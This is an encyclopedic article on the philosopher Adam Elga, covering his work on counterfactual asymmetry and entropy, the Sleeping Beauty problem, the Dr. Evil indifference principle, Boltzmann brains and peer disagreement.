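# Adam Elga: His Career and Philosophical Work

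## Education, career and early work on the direction of time

Adam Elga (born 1974) is a professor of philosophy at Princeton University. He works on rational belief and choice: how confident people should be given their evidence, and how they should act when uncertain. Most philosophers first learn of him through his five-page 2000 paper on the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what someone who wakes without knowing the day should believe about a coin toss. The same kind of reasoning is useful in cosmology, because some theories of the universe differ mainly in how many observers like us they predict. When the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Elga on the *Mindscape* podcast in January 2026, he introduced him as one of the world's experts on such questions. In the interview, Elga described himself as "addicted to rationality" and said this connects his work, from the direction of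 time to decision theory.

The field is formal epistemology, the study of rational belief using mathematical tools, mainly probability theory. Its basic notion is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences, your new credence in a hypothesis H after learning E should equal your old credence in H given E. This is your old credence in H and E together divided by your old credence in E.

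Suppose a refrigerator holds 20 eggs, 4 of them bad, and you know that 3 of the bad eggs and 2 of the good ones would float in water. If you take one at random, your credence that it is bad should be 4/20, or 0.2. You put it in water and it floats. Three of the five eggs that would float are bad, so your credence should rise to 3/5, or 0.6 (in the terms of the rule, 0.15 divided by 0.25). Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but Elga has taken part in disputes about cases where it is unclear what the evidence is, or whether a single number can represent a person's opinion.

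### Studies and appointments

His earliest publication is in computational neuroscience. *A coupled attractor model of the rodent head direction system* (Redish, Elga and Touretzky, 1996) describes a simulated neural network that tracks which way a rat is facing. Certain cells in a rat's brain fire fastest when its head points in a particular direction, so the current heading appears as a hill of activity across a population of these cells. The model links two such populations, which represent two brain regions. While the head is still, connections between cells with the same preferred direction keep the two hills aligned. When the head turns, a second set of connections, offset by 10 degrees and stronger the faster the turn, moves the hills. Redish and colleagues fed the model head turns recorded from freely moving rats, and its error typically stayed within 20 degrees in runs shorter than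 three minutes. The paper gives a Princeton address for Elga and lists his present address as the Department of Linguistics and Philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

He received his doctorate there in 2001 with a thesis titled *Counterfactuals, dispositions, and conscious experience*, subtitled "Essays on Entropy". The library record lists the philosopher Ned Hall as the other contributor, which usually means the supervisor. The Josephine de Kármán Fellowship Trust supported the research.

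Elga was teaching at Princeton by the autumn of 2001. The course list on his Princeton page begins that term with a course in the philosophy of science and a junior seminar called "Should you believe what will make you happy?". He spent 2014–15 as Deutsche Bank Member at the Institute for Advanced Study, a separate research centre in the same town, where he studied why markets and politics tend to produce systems that look robust but are fragile, such as power grids and banking networks. *The Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly anthology of selected papers, has reprinted two of his papers, "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007) and "Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp" (2010).

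### Lewis on why the past does not depend on the present

If you had left home ten minutes later this morning, the rest of your day might have gone differently, but yesterday would have been the same. This is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would have happened if something had been different. Later events depend on earlier ones but, roughly speaking, earlier ones do not depend on later ones. Philosophers call this the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence. Many theories of causation explain "C caused E" as roughly "without C, E would not have happened", and according to causal decision theory, an agent should choose by what each act would bring about. If earlier events depended just as much on later ones, both kinds of theory would face problems.

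Physics does not obviously supply the asymmetry. Under deterministic laws such as Newton's, the complete state of the world at one moment fixes the states after it and also the states before it. David Lewis (1941–2001), the Princeton metaphysician whose work sets the terms of this debate, did not want to rule out backward causation by definition. So he gave an account of counterfactuals with no built-in direction of time, and hoped that the asymmetry would follow from this account together with a contingent fact about our world.

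In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), Elga tests that hope with the example of a fried egg. Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. We want it to be true that if she hadn't cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05, but we don't want it to be true that if she hadn't cracked it, she wouldn't have taken an egg out of the refrigerator at 7:55.

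On Lewis's analysis, "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds when C is true in the A-world most similar to the actual world. What would have happened without the cracking therefore depends on which world without it is most similar to ours. Lewis ranks worlds first by how well they avoid big, widespread and varied violations of actual law, and second by how large a region of space and time matches actual history perfectly. He calls any violation of actual law a miracle. There are three candidates for the most similar world.

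In the first, W1, Gretta does not crack the egg and nothing breaks the laws. Since the laws are deterministic and W1 differs from our world at 8:00, it differs at every other time too, including the whole past. In W2, history matches ours exactly until shortly before 8:00, when a tiny miracle occurs. For example, a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain and she puts the egg back. After that, events follow the laws and the future differs from ours. W2 is more similar to our world than W1 because it matches almost all of our past and its miracle is too small to count against it.

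The trouble could come from W3, which matches the actual world perfectly from 8:05 onwards, with a miracle at 8:05 joining that future to a past in which nobody cracked an egg. Lewis thought that this miracle would have to be enormous. After 8:05 our world is full of traces of the cracking, such as Gretta's memory, bits of egg stuck to the pan and perhaps a neighbour's videotape, and W3 must contain them all too. But if she never cracked the egg, the traces should be missing just before 8:05, so the miracle would have to create every one of them. If Lewis is right, the asymmetry follows, because changing the past to fit our future takes a huge miracle, while changing the future to fit our past takes only a tiny one.

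| World without the cracking | Matches actual history | Miracle needed, according to Lewis | Miracle needed, according to Elga |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | At no time | None | None |
| W2 | Until shortly before 8:00 | Tiny | Tiny |
| W3 | From 8:05 onwards | Huge | Tiny |

### The egg run backwards

Elga argues that W3 needs only a tiny miracle. His argument uses statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and entropy by the motions of very many particles.

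If we take the exact state of the world at 8:05, with the cooked egg in the pan, reverse the velocity of every particle and run the laws forwards, the particles retrace their paths. The egg gives its heat back to the pan and uncooks. Vibrations in the metal and sound waves in the room converge on the egg, congeal it into a ball and throw it up into the shell, which seals around it. The laws permit all of this. The process is what happened between 8:00 and 8:05, played in reverse, so anything we learn about how delicate it is will also hold for running the real 8:05 back to the real 8:00.

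The reversed state is extremely delicate. Many microscopic arrangements of particles match it in temperature, pressure and other large-scale properties. Physicists picture these arrangements as points in phase space, an abstract space with one point for each possible combination of positions and momenta. Arrangements that lead to an egg leaping back into its shell fill only a minute fraction of the relevant volume. More important to Elga, they are scattered in tiny specks and thin strands, so almost every near neighbour of an egg-leaping arrangement is one in which the egg just sits there and cools.

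In the reversed process, shifting a few molecules in the pan makes them bump into their neighbours at slightly wrong angles. Those neighbours disturb others, and the disturbance spreads from the pan into the air. The converging waves never form, so the egg stays in the pan. In the unreversed world, this amounts to starting with the actual state at 8:05, moving a few molecules of the pan, and running the laws backwards. The egg never jumps out of the pan on the way back to 8:00, so in this altered past it never fell in. The resulting world is W3, which requires only a tiny miracle.

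In W3, going forward in time, the egg formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime. It grew less and less rotten, then warmed up, and by 8:05 it looked exactly like a freshly fried egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's videotape came about in similarly absurd ways. Elga thinks Lewis was wrong to assume that without a cracking there would be no traces of one before 8:05. W3 contains such traces before then, and they are all false. Lewis had also held that the many separate traces of an event jointly guarantee, given the laws, that it happened (he called this the asymmetry of overdetermination). Elga argues that they do not, since worlds with true traces and worlds with false ones can differ by a slight change to a few molecules.

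Given this result, W2 and W3 each contain one small miracle and match actual history on one side of it. The analysis therefore gives no reason to count W2, which shares our past, as closer than W3, which shares our future. This damages the analysis, because it was meant to favor W2.

One step in the argument rests on plausibility more than proof. In standard physics, nearly all states close to the reversed state behave normally. But a small miracle in Lewis's sense changes only a few particles in one place, and such changes can produce only a small fraction of the nearby states. Elga calls it an empirical claim that some such change is enough to produce normal behaviour, and supports it by tracing the collisions outwards from the pan. How far the disturbance spreads depends on how strongly the parts of a system interact. He thinks the claim holds for many everyday processes, such as milk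 mixing into coffee and balloons popping, and it is hard to see why an egg in a pan would be an exception.

### Holding the early universe fixed

A defender of Lewis may object that although W3 barely violates the fundamental laws, it severely violates the second law of thermodynamics, according to which entropy (loosely, disorder) does not decrease in an isolated system. One repair is to add a further test of similarity that also counts violations of the laws of the special sciences, including the second law, against a world. W3 then ranks far below W2. This repair keeps most of Lewis's machinery, but its defender must explain why a statistical regularity should carry so much weight in a ranking that began with the fundamental laws.

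The more influential successor comes from David Albert, a philosopher of physics whose seminar on the direction of time Elga thanks in his paper. Albert proposes to treat it as a law that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which he calls the past hypothesis. *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2022) summarises his view as follows: we hold the past hypothesis fixed whenever we evaluate a counterfactual, and this produces the asymmetry. Barry Loewer has built a full analysis of counterfactuals on Albert's work, and Heitmann (2024) takes that analysis as a starting point in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*.

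The past hypothesis excludes W3 because W3 did not develop from a low-entropy beginning. Further back in W3's past, the region affected by the miracle is larger and its contents look more decayed. This approach also needs no miracles. Kutach, in *The Entropy Theory of Counterfactuals*, develops a theory of this kind and finds that it lets us keep the past mostly fixed while the imagined event comes about through natural physical development. On this account, Gretta puts the egg back because tiny differences in the particles, present all along, lead to it.

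Yet Kutach concludes that the theory fails to explain the asymmetry, and there is a simple, related worry. If we insist on a special state at one end of time and leave the other end free, it is no surprise that our counterfactuals are asymmetric. Lewis had wanted to avoid building in a direction of time. Albert can answer that the low-entropy beginning is a fact about the world and not a stipulation about the word "if", but he still has to say why we should hold that fact fixed, rather than some fact about the far future, when we ask what would have happened. Elga's paper does not settle this, but it makes it very hard to believe that an account can succeed without mentioning entropy.

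The rest of the dissertation makes more ambitious use of entropy. An ordinary rock dropped into hydrofluoric acid will dissolve almost regardless of what is going on far away. Elga calls such a disposition robust, and in the second chapter of *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and Conscious Experience* (2001) he argues that things have robust dispositions to melt, explode or hatch because entropy increases over time. The egg example illustrates the same asymmetry, since small disturbances make little difference to the process when it runs forwards but almost any disturbance ruins it when it runs backwards.

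In the third chapter, Elga considers a world with dynamical laws much like ours in which entropy does not increase. He argues that any system there that changes thermodynamically has no experiences, because having an experience requires certain robust dispositions that such a system lacks. Someone who holds that experience depends only on what actually happens in a brain, and not on what the brain would have done under slightly different conditions, has no reason to accept that requirement.

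Elga disagreed with Lewis again in "Infinitesimal chances and the laws of nature" (2004). Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever system of truths best combines simplicity, informativeness and, where chance is involved, fit. Fit is the probability that the system assigns to the actual course of history. This measure fails if history contains infinitely many chance events. If a coin is tossed forever, the exact sequence of results has probability zero whether the coin is fair or biased 70 to 30 towards heads, so both hypotheses have the same fit. Elga argues that replacing the zeros with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, does not solve the problem. He proposes asking instead whether the actual history is typical according to the system. A sequence with about half heads is typical for a fair coin but not for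 the biased one.

### Collaborators and teaching

Ten of the 25 publications on the Princeton University page have co-authors, seven of them from 2018 or later. In the same year as the paper on chance, Elga, Frank Arntzenius and John Hawthorne published "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding", about cases in which infinitely many choices, each sensible on its own, together lead to disaster. In their best-known example, Eve decides whether to take each of infinitely many slices of an apple. Any one slice is worth having whatever she does about the others, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden. Binding means committing in advance to stop somewhere, and the puzzle is whether an agent who cannot do so has reasoned badly or is merely unlucky.

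Elga has written with Andy Egan on how far people can doubt their own opinions, with Johan Gustafsson on agents whom a bookmaker could exploit, and with Agustín Rayo on minds that store information in separate fragments. He and Daniel Oppenheimer wrote about failures that cascade through linked systems, and he and the psychologists Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths ran experiments on choices about existential risk.

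His teaching has ranged about as widely, from introductory logic to the neural basis of free will and, in 2023, longtermism. In 2008 he gave a graduate seminar on time and entropy. Between autumn 2013 and spring 2016 he taught three freshman seminars on argument mapping, in which students diagram how the claims in a philosophical text support one another. In 2018 Simon Cullen, Elga and two co-authors published a field study of argument visualization with first-year undergraduates. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that it compared groups of students without assigning them at random. This is often the only practical way to study a real course, but the students who took the course may have differed from the others to begin with.

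In autumn 2025 he gave a graduate seminar on beliefs about who one is or what time it is. The syllabus (Elga 2025, in *Decision Theory*) starts with a week of readings in favour of treating such beliefs as a special kind, then a week of readings against. Later sessions covered the fine-tuning of the physical constants as evidence for God or for many universes, and the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield visited in November to lead a class on their paper "Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain", which concerns the suspicion that one is a short-lived accident of random particles with false memories of a past. A week later the students read Elga's answer to the same problem.

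## Self-locating belief, from Sleeping Beauty to Boltzmann brains

You could know the whole history of the world and still not know what time it is. If the world contained two people with exactly your experiences, you might also not know which one you were. Beliefs about who or where you are, or what time it is, are called self-locating. Conditionalization tells you how to revise your beliefs when you learn something about the world as a whole, but philosophers disagree about how to extend it to cases where you learn about your place in the world. Much of the disagreement concerns Sleeping Beauty, a thought experiment that Elga discussed in 2000.

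### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. All the wakings feel the same, and Beauty knows the plan in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

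In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), Elga says that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker named the problem after first learning of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Elga told Carroll that he heard of it from Stalnaker. A version had also appeared in game theory, where Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave reasons for two different answers in 1997 and endorsed neither.

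One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. This is suggestive, but a defender of 1/2 can ask why we should count wakings rather than experiments. Elga's own argument for 1/3 doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three predicaments: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2).

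1. Suppose she learned that the coin landed tails. She would then be in T1 or T2, which feel the same and belong to the same course of history, so she should give them equal credence. Learning this would not have changed the ratio between them, so they must have been equal already: P(T1) = P(T2).
2. Suppose she learned instead that it is Monday. She would then be in H1 or T1. The researchers don't need the result until Tuesday, so they could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, and the timing should make no difference to her opinion. She would then be wondering how a fair coin will land when someone tosses it, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So P(H1) = P(T1).
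3. All three credences are equal and they add up to 1, so each is 1/3. The coin landed heads only in H1, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

David Lewis, whose account of counterfactuals Elga was criticizing at about the same time, defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and Lewis held that waking gives her no new evidence about the coin. He accepted the first step of Elga's argument, so he divided the other half equally between T1 and T2. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she eliminates T2, and her credence in heads rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, which is 2/3. Elga and Lewis therefore disagree about the second step.

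| View | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| "Double halfers" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

It is hard to accept that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 once she learns it is Monday, since she is certain that the coin is fair and it may not have been tossed yet. Lewis replied that she learns something about the future, that she isn't in it yet, and so need not match her credence to the known chance. Double halfers avoid the 2/3, but they have to say that when Beauty rules out T2, all of its credence goes to T1, although what she learned is equally compatible with T1 and H1.

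Elga's answer has a drawback too. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 between Sunday and Monday, although she has learned nothing new about the world and her memory is still intact. Elga accepts this. The time had no bearing on the coin on Sunday, but it does on Monday, because her credence in heads is 1/2 if she supposes it is Monday and 0 if she supposes it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is a weighted average of the two. The case is therefore a counterexample to even a very cautious form of Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says that if you are certain you will have a particular credence tomorrow, without any new information or mental mishap, you should have it today.

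### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The first step of the argument relied on treating two indistinguishable predicaments alike. Elga generalized this in 2004 in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, where he imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. Dr. Evil gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. It says that the Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate does not surrender, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so the threat can work only if he should doubt that he is Dr. Evil.

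To say how much Dr. Evil should doubt that he is Dr. Evil, Elga uses centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world together with a marked individual and time, and it represents the predicament of being that person at that time in that world. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals cannot tell their situations apart. According to Elga's indifference principle, "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." So Dr. Evil should have credence 1/2 that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

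Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to take the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat, in some quite different world, as seriously as the hypothesis that your life is what it seems, which Elga calls absurd. We can reasonably presume against theories on which the world is nothing like what we believe. But he held in 2004 that no such presumption applies when we already accept what the world is like and are only asking where we are in it.

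His argument for the principle concerns a man named Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and the next morning he and the duplicate wake up feeling exactly the same. Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which the researchers toss during the night and which makes no difference to the duplication. He then makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

- It should be 10%, because he knows the chance and has learned nothing about the result.
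- It should also be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, because the toss has nothing to do with who he is.
- It should also be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The last two claims can both hold only if "tails and Al" is as probable as "tails and duplicate", so each gets half of the 90% for tails, or 45%. By the second claim, "heads and Al" is a ninth as probable as "tails and Al", or 5%. That leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

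The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with another case. This time the researchers let Al wake up if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and they keep the other in a coma. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what Al is supposing in the third claim. Elga argues that waking up gives him no evidence about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%. If he should instead trust his memories of being Al and conclude that the coin landed heads, then the person who woke up would be entitled to announce with relief that he had made it, however the coin landed, and Al could foresee this the night before.

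Elga admits that he is somewhat uncomfortable with the practical consequences. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and each to be tortured if it ever surrendered. He should then think that he is probably one of them, and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by building thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil by building millions, so the fate of the Earth would, strangely, depend on who could build more brains.

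### Does indifference have an argument behind it?

The coma case has drawn the strongest criticism. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that it assumes what it is meant to prove. Suppose that Al, waking up in the version where nobody is in a coma, is 90% confident that he is Al. He gives 9% to "heads and Al" (90% of 10%) and 9% to "tails and duplicate" (10% of 90%). If he learns that one of these two is true, his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he already thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

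The calculation is correct, but an argument can be useful even when one of its premises amounts to the conclusion, if that premise is easier to see. Someone who finds it obvious that waking up tells Al nothing about the coin learns from the argument to accept indifference too. But anyone who thinks Al's memories are slight evidence that he is Al, and not the duplicate, will reject both the premise and indifference. Azhar and colleagues regard indifference as a reasonable default, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough.

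In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejects the principle itself. He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, as with a roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where we don't, as with a nuclear attack later this century. New evidence can turn risk into uncertainty. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, hears that he won. The number on the die must now match the winner's, so her opinion about the die becomes as vague as her opinion about the race. In the same way, waking up in the coma case links the coin's result to who Al is. If Al has no definite credence about who he is, he no longer has one about the coin. He can still treat the two hypotheses alike, for instance by letting his opinion of each range from 0.2 to 0.8.

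This objection is more damaging than the charge of circularity, because it also describes what Al could think instead. It avoids a problem that Weatherson raises about infinitely many duplicates. If each has a serial number and you give every number the same credence, that credence must be zero, yet you are certain that you have some number. Normally, the probabilities of the individual numbers would add up to the probability of having some number. Some cosmological models do contain infinitely many observers. The drawback is that a very wide range of credences gives Dr. Evil little guidance on whether to surrender. Elga has argued separately that rational credences are never ranges.

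Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and denies that rationality places any constraint on such credences beyond consistency. When a coin lands or a person wakes up without an alarm, a physical process determines the outcome, and our credences can be based on facts about that process. But no process puts you in Dr. Evil's body or the duplicate's. Both people exist, and there is no further physical fact to find out. If you bet on which one you are, both of you will bet the same way, so the best bet depends only on how much you care about each person's winnings. A credence of 1/2 expresses equal concern for the two, which Adlam thinks nobody is obliged to feel.

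In conversation with Carroll, Elga responded to views of this kind with a case in which a *Star Trek* transporter sends copies of you to identical rooms on two ships. Outside one room is a pizza party, and outside the other is an airlock leading into space. He finds it hard to believe that there is no answer to whether you should open the door. Adlam can say that there is an answer once you have settled how much you care about each copy. But a person standing at the door seems to be wondering what will happen to her, not how much she cares about each copy.

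### Boltzmann brains

Some theories that cosmologists take seriously describe a universe so large and long-lived that random fluctuations will eventually produce almost any finite arrangement of matter, repeatedly. Some of these arrangements will be conscious brains with apparent memories of lives they never had, known as Boltzmann brains. They would be extremely rare at any given moment, but over the whole history of the universe they would vastly outnumber ordinary people, even counting only those with experiences exactly like yours. If the universe is like this, the indifference principle implies that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

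Carroll thinks this reasoning undermines itself. If you are a random fluctuation, your memories of learning physics and observing the universe are noise, so you have no grounds for the cosmology that led you to that conclusion. On his view, a theory on which most observers like us are Boltzmann brains cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving such theories very little credence from the start and looking for a cosmology without Boltzmann brains.

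In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), Elga points out that the threat seems to run in both directions. If you decide that you are not a Boltzmann brain, you can trust the cosmological evidence again, and it leads you back to the conclusion that you are one. There seems to be nowhere to stop. His reply is that this appearance is an illusion, and he shows why with a simpler case of the same kind, about unreliable vision. (He and Andy Egan had earlier discussed a similar case about memory.)

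You swallow a pill from a bottle you are fairly sure contains aspirin. Then you read "Labelscramble (50mg)" on the label. Labelscramble is a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the real text on pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you have taken a drug that makes them untrustworthy, but if you don't, you seem to have no reason to think you took it. What you should believe depends on how likely you were to experience reading those words under each hypothesis, and Elga works through three versions of the case.

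In the first, you were certain beforehand that the bottle was accurately labelled and that your eyes were perfect unless you had taken Labelscramble. The probability of seeing that label without having taken the drug was therefore 0, so your credence that you took it should go to 1. You can conclude this without trusting your eyes, because only the drug could have led you to have that experience, whether the label was real or hallucinated.

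In the second version, you began with a small and roughly equal credence in each of many "fishy" hypotheses, such as a different hallucinogen, a mislabelled bottle or an eye disease. Each made the experience about equally probable. You should now be confident that something fishy is going on, but if there are *k* such hypotheses, your credence in each should be only about 1/*k*. With 50 of them, your credence that you took Labelscramble would be about 2%.

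In the third version, you know that a mislabelled bottle always carries the name of a real drug, while Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 such strings, and almost all are gibberish. A readable label is therefore overwhelming evidence that you did not take Labelscramble, though it is still evidence that something is wrong. In all three versions, you reach a definite state of opinion and have no reason to change it.

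In the Boltzmann case, if the indifference principle is false, you may be able to believe in a large universe and remain confident that you are an ordinary human, without instability. If it is true, you cannot, and the main remaining possibilities are that you are a human in a small universe or a Boltzmann brain in a large one. The third version applies here. Random brains could have any experience, and most of those experiences would be incoherent, so a long and orderly experience like yours is far more probable for a human. You should therefore conclude that the universe is small, even though the cosmological evidence seems to favor a large one. This is close to what Carroll recommends, but it does not depend on his claim that the alternative undermines itself.

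Elga then grants that the evidence for a large universe may be strong enough to remove even this advantage. Other strange hypotheses, such as that you are insane or that everyone you have met is an actor, then come back into play, and your credence spreads out among them as in the second version. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that the Boltzmann hypothesis might predict your experience far better than any rival. You should then be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, and this opinion would also be stable, for the same reason as in the first version.

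So the paper removes an argument against believing that you are a Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't settle what you should believe. Elga notes that his model assumes an updating rule in the spirit of the self-sampling assumption, which depends on the fraction of a universe's observers who have experiences like yours. But his own answer to Sleeping Beauty belongs with a different rule, the self-indication assumption, which favors universes with more such observers. With enough Boltzmann duplicates of you, that rule would cancel the advantage of the small universe. The resulting opinion might still be stable, but it would be much less welcome.

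### Keeping the cosmology and dropping indifference

In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) also compare how well the hypotheses predict your experience, but reach a different conclusion about the universe. They are willing to believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains if physicists find good evidence for one. But they reject the step from "most observers with my experiences are Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably a Boltzmann brain".

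They start by assuming that, before hearing any cosmology, you were right to be very confident that you are an ordinary observer. Suppose your odds of being a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100 (they think the real figure is far lower). To bring you to even odds, your total evidence would have to be 100 times as probable if you are a Boltzmann brain as if you are not. It is actually less probable, because a random brain is so unlikely to have coherent experiences, and so your evidence lowers the odds.

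The evidence supports a universe full of Boltzmann brains, and such a universe makes it more likely that you are one, but it does not follow that the evidence supports your being one. One claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. If a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2, that makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and landing on 2 or 3 would make it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. But a ball that landed on 1 or 2 cannot have landed on 3 or 4.

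The arithmetic is sound, and it explains well why the sceptical argument is tempting. The disagreement with Elga is over what follows if indifference is true. If physicists found strong evidence for such a universe, Dogramaci and Schoenfield would believe that countless brains have exactly their experiences, that nearly all of those brains are deluded, and that they are not. Someone who accepts indifference can accept all their probability comparisons and still conclude that the universe must be small. Their solution therefore depends on the case against indifference.

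### Elga's position in 2026

In the interview with Carroll, Elga still leaned towards 1/3 and towards indifference, but said that Boltzmann brains had "thrown my confidence in this whole business to hell". Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that a person who sees an apple has stronger evidence than a brain that only seems to see one. Elga is suspicious of that view, at least in its extreme forms, so the problem troubles him more than it does them.

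He is also unhappy about what his answer to Sleeping Beauty implies for science. In that case, tails gains credence because it leads to more wakings. By the same reasoning, a cosmological theory gains credence because it predicts more observers with your experiences, and a philosopher could settle a question in physics from an armchair by counting them. Asked whether he was committed to this, Elga replied, "I am forced to answer yes, though I don't like it." Carroll suggested considering only the probability a theory gives to there being at least one such observer. A theory that guarantees one could then at most double its odds against a rival that gives a 50% chance of one, however many duplicates it predicts. Elga had not studied the proposal, but liked that it limits the effect.

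Elga is now attracted to a solution on which some predicaments deserve less credence than others from the outset. We already give a low prior to the theory that we are brains in vats, although our experience cannot rule it out. Perhaps being a deluded, randomly formed brain deserves a low prior too, even within a universe where such brains are common. Elga once suggested this to Schoenfield as an addition to the view she shared with Dogramaci, though he didn't believe it himself. By the time Schoenfield and Dogramaci visited his seminar, he was starting to accept it and they had given it up.

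This is a large change from 2004, when he denied any presumption against being in the deluded position once we know that the world contains it. An ordinary human and a Boltzmann brain with the same experiences in the same universe are similar centered worlds, so the indifference principle as he stated it then would need an exception. He wants the exception to be narrow. It would not let someone who steps out of a transporter assume that she is the original, because her duplicate isn't radically deluded or randomly formed.

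Carroll objected that a fluctuation could produce a whole office, or even everything we can observe, along with the brain, and asked why we should rule out being in such a fluctuation. He suggested that we can already work out from the laws of physics how common each kind of predicament is. Elga replied by describing a world that consists only of a series of on and off signals. If you begin by treating every possible sequence as equally probable, your credence that the next signal will be "on" stays at 1/2 no matter how many you observe. Anyone who learns from experience must therefore begin with a bias towards orderly worlds, and Elga hopes that a bias towards ordinary predicaments is no worse. But if he also keeps his answer to Sleeping Beauty, his credence in a universe full of duplicates rises in proportion to the number of duplicates, and his prior probability of being one of the deluded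 ones must be low enough to offset that.

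## Disagreement, self-doubt and precise probabilities

People often begin to doubt their own judgment when someone they respect looks at the same evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga asks how much you should change your view if you regard that person as your equal, or epistemic peer. Most philosophers use this term for someone who matches you in intelligence, care and knowledge of the evidence. Elga instead says that you count an adviser as a peer on a question if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken, supposing you disagree about it.

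### The equal weight view

According to the equal weight view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your credence in your own answer should match what Elga calls your "prior conditional probability" of being right. This is the probability you assigned before you worked through the question or heard the adviser's answer, conditional on what you now know about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you expected to be right in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements. If you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that you are right. So the view also covers advisers who are better or worse than you, and despite its name it doesn't always require you to give both opinions equal weight.

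Elga's main argument is that if you favored your own opinions, you could become almost certain that you had judged better than a friend just by comparing your opinions with hers. Suppose the two of you watch a series of two-horse races and disagree about which horse won each one. You began by thinking that you were equally good judges, and nobody tells you the results. If you should be 70% confident each time that you are right, then after ten races you should expect to have been right about seven of them. Treating the races as independent, you should be about 85% confident that you have the better record, and after 100 races you should be over 99.9% confident.

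Elga calls this bootstrapping and thinks it is absurd. If your credence is 50% for each race, the problem disappears, because after ten races you and your friend are equally likely to have the better record (about 38% each, with a 25% chance of a tie). An opponent might let the extra confidence shrink as the disagreements mount up, but Elga thinks even a single disagreement gives you no evidence that you are the better judge. He says this holds even if you really have judged the races more accurately, because comparing opinions can't reveal that.

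### The restaurant bill

The view seems to give the wrong answer in an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of disagreement* (2007). You and a friend each calculate your shares of the bill for a modest dinner. In Elga's version, your answer is $28 and hers is $280. Even if you are equally good at arithmetic, you should surely be more confident in your own answer. Elga agrees, because one circumstance of the disagreement is that her answer strikes you as insane. Before the meal, you would probably have said that in such a case the mistake was likely to be hers. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has turned out to be wrong in about half of such standoffs, your credence should return to 50%.

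In his 2026 conversation with Carroll, Elga restated the view as advice to defer to your earlier self. You imagine phoning yourself at the start of the meal, describing the disagreement, asking which of you is likely to be right, and accepting the answer. You should mention whether your friend's figure was $23 or minus $18 when yours was $20, but you shouldn't pass on the whole sum, because your earlier self would just repeat your calculation. Elga also recommends this as a practical exercise, which may show you that calling the other person a peer was only a "polite fiction". He most wants to rule out thinking beforehand that the chances are even and then deciding, once you disagree, that you are right.

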